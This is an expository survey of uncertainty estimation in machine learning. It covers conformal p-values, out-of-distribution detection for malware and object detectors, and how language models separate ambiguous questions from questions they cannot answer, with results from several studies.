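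Security researchers have used credibility in detecting malware (software written to cause harm), which attackers keep changing to escape detection. A classifier trained on this year's programs therefore gets worse in later years, a problem called concept drift. Transcend, a framework from 2017, withholds any prediction whose credibility or confidence is too low and leaves the program for an analyst.

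*Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) describes two original tests of Transcend, one on separating harmful Android apps from harmless ones and the other on sorting Windows malware into families. Transcend consistently identified drifting programs and did significantly better than a threshold on the classifier's output probabilities. Barbero and colleagues criticise the original evaluation as biased and the method as too slow for practical use. Their faster version, Transcendent, outperformed existing methods on data from 2014 to 2019.

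The two tasks involve different kinds of unfamiliar input. An app in a new style is still either harmful or harmless, so it has a correct label, like a foreign 7. A program from a new malware family is like the letter y because none of the old labels is correct for it. In both tasks, the goal is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong, whether because the program is new or because it fits two labels. The tests did not separate these causes.

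Transcend also defines its two numbers differently. Credibility is the p-value of the label that the classifier predicts, even if another label has a higher one. Confidence is one minus the highest p-value among the other labels. Suppose the classifier predicts that a program is "harmful", and that label has a p-value of 0.01 while "harmless" has 0.60. Transcend's credibility is 0.01 and its confidence is 0.40. By the definitions in the rest of this discussion, typicality is 0.60 and separation is 0.99. Credibility is low because the classifier and the p-values disagree, even though the program looks like an ordinary harmless one.

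Barbero and colleagues explain the method's success by interpreting credibility as the probability that the program comes from the old source. That interpretation is too strong, since a p-value of 0.32, the larger of the two in their illustration, is common among ordinary programs. Their system doesn't depend on it, because it chooses a threshold for each class by checking which values separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

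The choice of strangeness score also matters. For a support vector machine, they suggest a score that falls as an example moves away from the boundary, so a new harmful program far on the harmless side would look very typical. No score can distinguish a new malware family from harmless apps if their recorded features are identical, a case Barbero and colleagues also discuss.

### Objects in photographs

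A more recent test comes much closer to measuring power. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) studies systems that draw a box around each object in a photograph and label it. Such a system may label a giraffe as a horse because "giraffe" is not on its list of labels.

PLUM measures how far the features inside a detector's box are from the nearest class average. It then ranks this distance among boxes of similar size that match it in whether they touch the edge of the picture. The result is closely related to typicality. In one example, the detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with a confidence of 0.96, but the giraffe's PLUM value was 0.002, compared with 0.92 for a real horse.

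Comparing objects only with others of similar size and cropping keeps false alarms from falling mainly on small or cropped objects. It can also improve detection of unfamiliar objects. Lee and colleagues give an artificial example in which small boxes always have larger distances than big ones, whether or not the object is familiar. Using a separate threshold for each size, instead of one for all boxes, raises the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.92.

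On real photographs, PLUM had AUROCs of 0.915 and 0.945 for a detector trained on everyday objects and 0.951 and 0.975 for one trained on road scenes. These were the best results among methods that did not use another trained model. The comparison boxes came from photographs used to train the detector, so they may not be exchangeable with new ones. Lee and colleagues therefore checked the false-alarm rate in each group as well as proving a bound. They did not test ambiguous objects.

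### Rare inputs and overconfidence

Typicality may also help a system judge how far to trust a prediction for an input that is rare but in scope. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define the atypicality of an input x as

a(x) = −max_y log p(x | y)

The atypicality score is based on the best-fitting class, as the largest label p-value is, but it uses a density instead of a rank. The researchers estimated the density from the features of trained networks and grouped test inputs by atypicality and confidence.

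At equal confidence, the network is less accurate on atypical inputs, so it is more overconfident about them. This held for photographs, text and datasets in which some classes are rare. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also prove a version of this result for logistic regression, a classifier whose raw score is a weighted sum of the input's features. If the features are independent and normally distributed, the classifier's average overconfidence increases with the input's distance from the centre of the distribution, under certain conditions on the amount of data and the strength of the true relationship. This happens partly because an error in the weights changes the raw score more when the features are large. The effect is larger with fewer training examples.

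Using atypicality to correct a model's stated probabilities improved both calibration and accuracy. In a case study on skin lesions, the correction improved performance across different skin tones without telling the model which group a patient belonged to.

Unlike most others, the study scored the same inputs for both confidence and typicality. It shows that typicality adds information about errors. It does not show that typicality separates out-of-scope inputs from ambiguous ones, because every test input had a correct label among the model's options and nobody marked which low-confidence inputs were truly ambiguous.

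### From p-values to sets of distributions

In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) connect the two approaches by turning label p-values into a credal set, the set of probability distributions that some researchers use to represent epistemic uncertainty. They do this for conformal prediction with held-back calibration data. No distribution in the set may give a group of labels a probability above the largest p-value in that group. If 4 has a p-value of 0.62 and 9 has 0.58, for example, no distribution may give 9 a probability above 0.58.

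The probabilities of the ten digits must add up to 1, so a distribution can meet this rule only if the largest p-value is 1. For a letter whose largest p-value is 0.004, no distribution meets it. Chau and colleagues solve this by replacing the largest p-value with 1 and leaving the others unchanged. Caprio's earlier version could instead divide every p-value by the largest. The following table applies both methods to the three invented images from the discussion of typicality and separation.

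| Image | Two largest p-values | After replacing the largest | After dividing by the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 4 | 0.700 and 0.002 | 1 and 0.002 | 1 and 0.003 |
| A smudge, 4 or 9 | 0.620 and 0.580 | 1 and 0.580 | 1 and 0.935 |
| The letter y | 0.004 and 0.003 | 1 and 0.003 | 1 and 0.750 |

Replacement makes the letter look like a clear digit, while division makes it look like a smudge. Both hide from the user that every label fits badly. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that the change removes the warning given by an empty prediction set, and say that a system can report the original maximum separately as credibility.

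The replacement leaves the second-largest p-value unchanged. This value is provably the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions in the set can give to any group of labels. Separation is one minus this number, so high separation means that all the distributions in the set nearly agree, though for a letter they nearly agree on a wrong answer.

Another summary, generalised Hartley, averages the base-2 logarithm of the prediction set's size over all error levels. If the other eight p-values are negligible, the smudge gets 0.58 bits, because the set contains two labels at every error level below 0.58 and one label above it. The letter gets at most 0.003 × log₂ 10, or about 0.01 bits, so a system that relied on this number would treat the letter as one of its most certain cases.

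### Detecting shifts and rejecting doubtful answers

Chau and colleagues tested these summaries on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using them to distinguish new images of the kind it was trained on from images in four other datasets. The strangeness score was one minus the softmax probability, so the highest softmax probability ranks images almost the same way as typicality, apart from ties.

| Measure | CIFAR-100 (other objects) | CIFAR-10.1 (a new test set for the same classes) | Clothing | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
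|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | 0.862 | 0.601 | 0.957 | 0.689 |
| Second-largest p-value | 0.854 | 0.601 | 0.928 | 0.686 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.857 | 0.599 | 0.948 | 0.686 |
| One minus highest softmax probability | 0.855 | 0.599 | 0.941 | 0.686 |
| Size of prediction set at 5% error | 0.539 | 0.505 | 0.551 | 0.516 |

The first four rows are very close because all four measures depend on the same softmax vector. These measures detect unfamiliar images when the network splits its probability between labels, as it would for a smudge, but miss those it labels with confidence. Typicality's stand-in and the second-largest p-value give similar results, which agrees with the earlier argument that this strangeness score can't separate out-of-scope inputs from ambiguous ones.

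The last row shows how much information a single error level can lose. At 10% error, prediction set size had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on every collection. This is probably because the network was accurate enough for every set to contain one label or none, and the replacement step filled the empty sets, removing what might have been the most useful signal.

In a second task, the system rejected its most uncertain predictions first. Chau and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions as the rejected share rose from 0% to 90%.

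| Measure | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised Hartley | 87.31 | 97.82 | 85.14 | 88.07 |
| Softmax entropy | 87.31 | 95.10 | 85.05 | 85.14 |
| One minus highest softmax probability | 87.28 | 96.73 | 85.30 | 86.88 |
| Size of prediction set at 5% error | 86.06 | 94.57 | 84.07 | 86.45 |

The full list of p-values was more useful than the size of one set, and on two collections it also did better than softmax entropy and the highest softmax probability. But this advantage depended on the strangeness score. With three other scores, the highest softmax probability did better than all five set-based summaries in every condition.

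Neither task had a separate group of ambiguous inputs. Chau and colleagues describe their summaries as measures of total uncertainty and do not try to separate its epistemic and aleatoric parts. They do not compare the summaries with an ensemble's mutual information.

### A negative result for numerical predictions

Chau and colleagues prove that for many numerical predictions, summaries based only on the set of p-values can't distinguish one input from another. Suppose a model predicts delivery times and has 19 calibration examples, and the strangeness score is the absolute difference between the predicted and actual times. If the model predicts 10 minutes for a new address, a possible time of 10 minutes has a score of zero and a p-value of 1. As the possible time moves away from 10 minutes, its p-value falls to 19/20, then 18/20, and so on down to 1/20.

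Every other address produces the same 20 values. Only their positions change, so a 30-minute prediction has its p-value of 1 at 30 minutes. One of the summaries is the gap between the highest and lowest entropy in the set of distributions over the possible ranks. This gap is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits, for every address.

Typicality fails for the same reason. Some delivery time always has a p-value of 1, even if the address is nonsense. The theorem applies whenever the strangeness score can take every value from the smallest calibration score upwards for every input, which includes scores that divide the difference by an estimate of local noise. The intervals may still be wider for some inputs, so a system can use their width, but the p-values alone do not show it.

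A developer could avoid the problem by adding the input's distance from the training data to the score. Even the best possible delivery time would then look unusual for an address far from all earlier ones, so typicality could fall. But the result would again depend on which distance measure the developer chose.

### What the benchmarks measure

High scores on out-of-scope benchmarks can be misleading because the photo collections often differ in cameras, scenes and styles as well as in the objects they show. Lee and colleagues check for this by scoring boxes that contain only background. A method that judges the object alone should do no better than chance on these boxes. In research they cite, VOS, a method that trains a detector on artificial outliers, lost most of its advantage when the familiar and unfamiliar objects came from the same collection. Another study they cite counted familiar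 objects in the supposedly unfamiliar collections.

The unfamiliar images may also be too easy to detect. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* criticises tests that ask an animal classifier to detect industrial objects, and recommends testing on unseen breeds instead. By this standard, a handwritten y is a harder test for a digit reader than a picture of clothing, which is easy.

Another problem is that benchmarks mix two kinds of change. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that is not on the model's list. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but keeps the same label, like a blurred cat or a rotated 4. Li and colleagues note that developers usually want a model to classify inputs of the second kind correctly rather than flag them. Training a network to be uncertain about unusual images can make it worse at this. In one of their tests, such training lowered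 accuracy on altered images by more than 10%, although it improved detection of most unlisted classes.

Li and colleagues' main objection to existing methods is that they don't measure whether an input came from another source. Softmax scores measure doubt about which listed label is right, and feature distances measure whether the network represents the input in an unusual way. When Li and colleagues tested a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks with pictures of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, because the features of cats and dogs overlapped.

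To measure how much information the features contain, one experiment trained a simple classifier on the features of both in-scope and out-of-scope images. Even with out-of-scope examples, which a real detector would not have, the classifier could not fully separate photographs of in-scope and out-of-scope objects. Its AUROC was below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

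Choosing which features to use was also difficult. When Li and colleagues used the out-of-scope images to select the most useful directions, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average. But directions that worked for one set of out-of-scope images made detection worse on others. A developer who tunes a distance on one benchmark may therefore make it worse at detecting the out-of-scope inputs the model later receives.

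Their one-dimensional example illustrates the same point about density. In-scope inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and out-of-scope inputs follow one with mean 2 and variance 1. Flagging inputs with low in-scope density, which are those far from 0 in either direction, gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging the largest inputs gives about 0.92. The second rule does better only because the out-of-scope inputs are centered to the right of 0, and it would fail if they were centered to the left.

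This criticism also applies to typicality, since label p-values often use softmax probabilities or feature distances. Li and colleagues say that an ideal detector would compare the input's probability under the in-scope and out-of-scope sources. Developers rarely know the out-of-scope source, so they have to use an imperfect test. The results for letters and giraffes show that such a test can still detect many unfamiliar inputs, but success on one dataset is weak evidence of success on another.

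### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare the two positions directly. A direct comparison would measure typicality and separation alongside epistemic and aleatoric estimates on the same clear, ambiguous and out-of-scope inputs. The closest is an artificial three-cluster experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues. In it, formability distinguished an isolated input from an ambiguous one, while conformal p-values indicated that the isolated input was acceptably typical. The experiment used only one kind of model and one strangeness score.

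Researchers could run a fuller test with existing data by combining the clear and ambiguous digits of Mukhoti and colleagues with letters. Both approaches would need to use the same trained networks and features, because otherwise a difference in features could look like a difference between the approaches.

| Study | Method | Both kinds tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukhoti and colleagues | feature density, then softmax entropy | yes, with digits and clothing | density had an AUROC of 0.999 in the best network and 0.714 in the worst |
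| Li and colleagues | softmax and raw scores | yes, with photographs | AUROC of about 0.6 between ambiguous and out-of-scope images |
| Mucsányi and colleagues | entropy decomposition and others | in separate tasks, with corrupted images as the unfamiliar kind | the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.78 to 0.99 |
| De Jong and colleagues | two decompositions | no, only in-scope inputs | no method fully separated the two quantities, though one epistemic estimate did so on ImageNet |
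| Papernot and McDaniel | typicality from neighbours' labels | no, only unfamiliar images | average typicality of 6% on letters |
| Barbero and colleagues | credibility and confidence | not separately | better rejection of unreliable malware predictions |
| Lee and colleagues | ranked feature distance | no, only unfamiliar objects | AUROC of 0.915 to 0.975 |
| Yuksekgonul and colleagues | density-based atypicality and confidence | no, only in-scope inputs | more overconfidence on atypical inputs |
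| Chau and colleagues | summaries of label p-values | no separate ambiguous group | about as good as softmax at detecting shifts, and sometimes better at rejecting errors |

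## Language models and open-ended answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it computes a softmax over its vocabulary, so in a narrow sense it is a classifier with a very long list of labels. But users care about the meaning of the whole answer, and nobody has a list of all possible meanings.

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The question has two readings, each with one right answer. Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 animated film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film.

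### What free text breaks

A digit reader can test every label on its list, but a language model can test only the answers it has generated, which may not include the right one. Adding candidates can raise the largest p-value but never lower it, so typicality would also depend on how many answers the system tried.

A question may also have more than one right answer. Conformal prediction assumes a single true label. Daheim and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* that this assumption fails when competent people disagree, for example about what score a scientific paper deserves.

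Prompts are not independent and identically distributed (IID), because a user's second message depends on the model's first answer. A developer can treat each whole conversation as one example, but a new version of the model may change how people reply. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that most research still concerns single questions, although people increasingly use these models as agents for complex tasks.

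The largest problem for out-of-scope reports is that training data is vast and often undisclosed. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) wanted to know how often certain facts occurred in several models' training data, but had to count occurrences in English Wikipedia instead. Counts from two other public collections gave similar proportions, but none of these counts shows what a particular model was trained on.

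Undisclosed training data can also make calibration unreliable. If a developer calibrates on public trivia questions that were in the training data, the model may answer them more confidently than new questions of the same kind. The two sets of questions are then not exchangeable, so the false-alarm bound no longer holds. Outsiders can't check for this overlap because they can't see the training data. Even a calibration set with no overlap represents only one use of the model. For example, questions from a tax office's website give little evidence of what else the model has learned.

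Dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts is also difficult. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) say in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that there is no tractable way to estimate the mutual information between the output and the parameters of a model this large. They instead approximate the epistemic part by how sharply an output's probability responds to small changes in the parameters.

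Unlike a digit reader, a chatbot can ask questions. If it must answer the snake question immediately, its uncertainty about the film is aleatoric, because the prompt doesn't specify which film the user means. If it can ask the user, the same uncertainty is reducible and therefore epistemic. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that whether to call uncertainty in a conversation aleatoric or epistemic is ultimately subjective.

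### Three different reports

A language model might usefully report any of three things:

- This prompt is unlike my calibration data.
- This question has several readings.
- I do not know the answer.

These can occur in any combination. The snake question is unusual on a tax website and ordinary in a film quiz, but it has two readings in both places. A question about an obscure poet's birthplace may be ordinary and clear, yet the model may not know the answer. Unlike a digit reader that receives a letter, a language model can often answer an unusual prompt correctly, so the first and third reports need separate evidence.

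A clear question can have several right answers, as when a user asks a model to name a desert animal. The model's answers may vary as much as if it were guessing, but the user needs no warning because any right answer will do.

### Sampling answers and grouping them by meaning

Semantic entropy, which dates from 2023, measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning.

1. Give the model the same question several times, choosing each token at random according to its probability.
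2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. "Scarlett Johansson" and "It was Johansson" belong together.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

The following invented results are for three models that each answer the snake question ten times.

| What the model knows | Answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Both films | 5 Holloway, 5 Johansson | 1 bit |
| Neither film, so it guesses between the two names | 5 Holloway, 5 Johansson | 1 bit |
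| Only the 2016 film | 10 Johansson | 0 bits |

The first model should respond with a question about which film the user means, and the second should respond "I don't know." Entropy can't be used to distinguish these two cases. The third model appears certain, although the question is just as ambiguous.

Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on a model's distribution of answers can solve this problem. They measure the model's ignorance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from the true one. If the two match, the divergence is zero. But the model could give the same distribution when the only right answer is the one to which it assigns the lowest probability. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the divergence is at least log K.

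When a question has only one right answer, entropy is informative. A model that splits its probability evenly between two answers gives the right one at most 0.5, and a model with a low average error rarely gives a wrong answer high probability. Grünefeld and colleagues found that on school mathematics problems, the uncertainty along a model's written reasoning predicted whether the final answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.807. Their aleatoric estimates did slightly better than the epistemic one, although errors on such problems should come from a lack of knowledge.

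### What happens when several answers are right

Tomov and colleagues tested six versions of three language models on questions with one right answer and on two collections (468 and 2,553 questions) in which many questions have several right answers. The scores below are the probability that a method correctly ranks two questions by the model's ignorance, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | One right answer | First collection | Second collection |
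|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on the model's hidden layers | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

This is a large drop, but the experiment defines ignorance as divergence from the frequencies in Wikipedia. For the name of a princess in *Frozen*, the Wikipedia counts were 188 for Elsa and 91 for Anna. A model that answered "Elsa" 99% of the time and "Anna" otherwise would always be right, yet it would have a divergence of about 1.3 bits. The experiment therefore shows that these methods can't measure how closely a model matches those frequencies, not that they fail to detect wrong answers.

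*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tests wrong answers directly. It uses *MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2025), a collection of questions with several answers, to build 539 sets of three matched questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second asks for any one of several right answers, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The third lacks a key detail, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification.

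The experiment compared 16 uncertainty scores on five models. In the table, a value of 1 means discarding the most uncertain responses first removes the wrong ones as efficiently as possible, and 0 means it works no better than discarding responses at random.

| Uncertainty score | Single answer | Several right answers | Single answer and unclear questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
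| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

The two complications have opposite effects on the scores. If a question has four equally good answers, a model that knows them all may give each a probability of 0.25. An uncertainty score based on that probability then rises from 0 to 2 bits, which can be mistaken for ignorance. With an unclear question, the models usually kept to one reading, so their uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers. Measures of variation may therefore not reveal that the question was unclear.

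The models almost never asked for clarification, but recognising ambiguity may not be the main obstacle. Su and Cardie (2026) found in *Knowing but Not Showing* that models often identify an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but otherwise overwhelmingly answer directly. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

The main experiment in *Why Don't You Know?* used models from 2024 and 2025, but a smaller test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 showed the same decline. Agreement between samples also can't reveal an error that a model makes every time. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods have this problem because they measure whether answers are consistent, and consistent answers may still be false.

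One remedy is to estimate ambiguity first and then interpret the uncertainty score accordingly. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones. Their system weights the first predictor by the estimated probability of ambiguity, a, and the second by 1 − a. Information about ambiguity improved error prediction for all six uncertainty scores they tried, in some cases by more than 10 points when the scale in the last table is converted to a 100-point scale.

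Semantic entropy was almost useless for estimating the ambiguity itself, with an AUROC of 0.54 for one model on AmbigQA, a standard collection of ambiguous questions. Estimates from the model's hidden layers were better, at 0.71 to 0.73. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also report that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA are ambiguous. Tomov and colleagues used TriviaQA as their set of questions with one right answer each, so their comparison was not entirely between clear and ambiguous questions.

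### Rewriting a question into its readings

Clarification ensembling, a method from 2024, tries to separate ambiguity from ignorance by changing the question.

1. Have a language model write several clarified versions, such as one that names the 1967 film and one that names the 2016 film.
2. Sample several answers to each version.
3. Average the entropy of the answers within each version. This estimates ignorance, because each version should have only one right answer.
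4. Subtract that average from the entropy of all the answers together. The remainder is the variation between versions, which estimates ambiguity.

The three invented models from before would give these results.

| What the model knows | Total (bits) | Within readings | Between readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both films | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither film, so it guesses evenly under both readings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
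| Only the 2016 film, so it answers "Johansson" to both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the entropy formula for an ensemble, with readings in place of members, except that disagreement between readings counts as aleatoric uncertainty instead of epistemic. The method distinguishes the first two models but still does not detect the problem with the third.

In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) call the third case suppression, because the model's ignorance hides the ambiguity. The opposite error, inflation, occurs when two versions mean the same thing but the model answers them differently because of their wording. They prove that when each reading has exactly one answer and no two readings share an answer, the entropy of the answers equals the entropy of the readings, so the answers add no information about ambiguity.

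They therefore leave the answers out. Their method generates clarified versions of the question, merges those with the same meaning, optionally estimates how plausible each reading is, and computes the entropy of the readings. For the snake question, two equally plausible readings would give an entropy of 1 bit, whatever the model knows about the actors.

They compared the methods on trivia questions, questions about pictures and requests for database queries. The new method's average AUROC for detecting ambiguity was 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. The gain was largest for database queries, where many different queries can correctly express one reading. The new method also generated 4 to 26 times less text. But an AUROC of 0.633 is not far above chance, so a question may still be ambiguous when the model finds only one reading.

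Nahum and colleagues also count it as an advantage that their ambiguity estimate was usually less correlated with ignorance. De Jong and colleagues' objection to this kind of test applies here too, since obscure questions may be harder both to interpret and to answer. The readings still come from a language model, which may not propose the 1967 film if its training data didn't mention it.

Another way to separate the causes is to see whether a clarification helps. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a system that uses ten sampled answers to attribute a model's uncertainty to ambiguity, missing knowledge or both. Clarifying the question reduced uncertainty most when the system had identified ambiguity as the cause and least when it had identified missing knowledge, as expected. The test used two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5.

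### Which readings the model can answer

Tang and colleagues argue that the right response depends on how many of a question's valid answers a particular model can give. They look for these answers with a method called CircleClar.

1. Ask the model several times to list all plausible answers, and merge those with the same meaning.
2. For each candidate, ask the model to write a clarified question to which that candidate is the only answer.
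3. Ask the model that clarified question several times.
4. Keep the candidate if it is the most common answer and its share reaches a threshold.

Suppose the list for the snake question contains Holloway, Johansson and a third actor who was in neither film. The model might answer each clarified question ten times and name Holloway nine times, Johansson ten times and the third actor twice. With a threshold of 70%, Holloway and Johansson remain, so the model should ask which film the user means. It should answer if only one candidate remains and decline if none do.

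CircleClar recovered the answers best in seven of twelve combinations of model and data set. It also did best overall at choosing whether to answer, ask or decline. Yet with GPT-5.5, it recovered exactly the right set of answers for only 19.9% of 1,000 ambiguous trivia questions. Tang and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to faulty reference answers, and acknowledge that a consistent false belief will pass the test.

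The decision rule is questionable when a model can answer only one reading of a question. A model that has learned the cast of only the 2016 film would answer "Johansson" without warning a user who meant the 1967 film. If it has also learned that the older film exists, it could add that its answer applies only to the newer one. CircleClar doesn't detect this case because it counts only readings that the model can answer.

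Counting the possible readings of a question can lead a system to ask for clarification it doesn't need. For example, the tallest building in the world may be the same whether one measures to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. Nahum and colleagues would count two readings, so a system that used their count might ask which one the user meant. Tang and colleagues treat clarifications with the same answer as equivalent, so their system would answer without asking.

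### Scoring how unusual a prompt is

None of these methods checks whether a prompt resembles earlier ones. For that, a system can use the model's internal representation of the prompt, which is a list of numbers that the network computes while processing it. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) does this in a filter that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It averages the representations of all the tokens in the second-to-last layer to get a vector f(x). It then computes the Mahalanobis distance to the average vector μ_c of each class c:

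d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

The matrix Σ describes how the filter's training prompts vary. Its inverse gives more weight to differences in directions where those prompts vary little. The filter flags a prompt if both distances exceed a threshold. This avoids the problem of undisclosed data, because the filter's developers know what they trained it on.

A developer can turn the distance into a p-value by ranking it among the distances of held-back prompts. Suppose a tax office has 999 held-back prompts, and three are at least as far from its average prompt as the snake question is. The p-value is 4/1000, or 0.004. If 599 of a film quiz's 999 held-back prompts are at least as far from the quiz's average prompt as the snake question is, the p-value is 0.6. The model and the question are the same in both cases, so the difference is entirely due to the reference data.

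This part of typicality carries over most directly. It needs no list of answers, and it has the same bound on false alarms if the prompts are exchangeable. But it doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. A question about a tax rule that changed last week may look ordinary, even though the model can't have learned the new rule.

### Filtering answers with conformal prediction

A developer can adapt conformal prediction to free text by treating sampled answers as a temporary list of labels. For an error level of 10%, the developer could proceed as follows.

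1. Collect 99 questions from the service, with a way to judge whether an answer is right.
2. Sample ten answers to each and group them by meaning. Let the strangeness score of a group be one minus its share of the ten.
3. For each question, record the score of the largest group that is right. If no group is right, record infinity.
4. Take the 90th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold.
5. For a new question, return every group whose score is at or below the threshold.

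If the new question is exchangeable with the other 99, the returned list contains a right answer with at least 90% probability. But if the model's samples include no right answer for more than nine of the 99 questions, the threshold is infinite, and filtering the samples can't provide this guarantee.

With a threshold of 0.7, the system returns every answer that appears at least three times in ten. It would return both names for the model that knows both films and for the one that guesses between them. For a model that guessed ten different names, it would return an empty list. Here an empty list indicates scattered guesses, so it is closer to "I do not know" than to "this prompt is unfamiliar". The guarantee also depends on the judge. If the judge accepts either actor, the list may contain a right answer to a question the user didn't mean to ask.

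Daheim and Gurevych avoid the open-ended list by applying conformal prediction to a decision that comes before the text, such as which teaching strategy a tutor should use or what score a reviewer should give. These decisions have a fixed list of options. When several people have labelled the same example, they include each person's label in the calibration data. This lowers the guaranteed coverage from 90% to 80% at an error level of 10%, although actual coverage is often close to 90%. The guarantee is relative to the labellers' opinions.

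### What a model could report today

A model on the tax website could defensibly report that the snake question is more unusual than 996 of 999 earlier prompts to that service. It should name the service and the period in which the developer collected the prompts. This comparison would not show that the question is unlike the model's training data. A developer with access to the full training data could search it for similar passages, but an outsider could at most report that a fact is rare in a public collection such as Wikipedia.

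When a question is ambiguous, the model could list the readings it has found and answer each one it can. It should not present the list as complete, because there may be readings it has not found. For example, it could list the two films it has found and prompt the user to choose the one they mean.

To report ignorance, a model needs graded questions from the same kind of use, each with its intended meaning already settled. Suppose the model's answers to each of 200 such questions agreed as little as its answers to the current one, and the most common answer was wrong for 60 of them. The model could then report an error rate of about 30% for similar questions. This figure doesn't apply to a prompt very unlike the graded ones, so the system should check for unusual prompts first, just as a digit reader should check typicality before separation. The system also needs an outside source, such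 as a database or a person, to catch false answers that the model gives every time.

Kirchhof and colleagues recommend that a model tell people in words which possibilities remain, why it can't decide between them and what information would help. They consider a number more suitable for a computer program that only has to decide whether to accept an answer.
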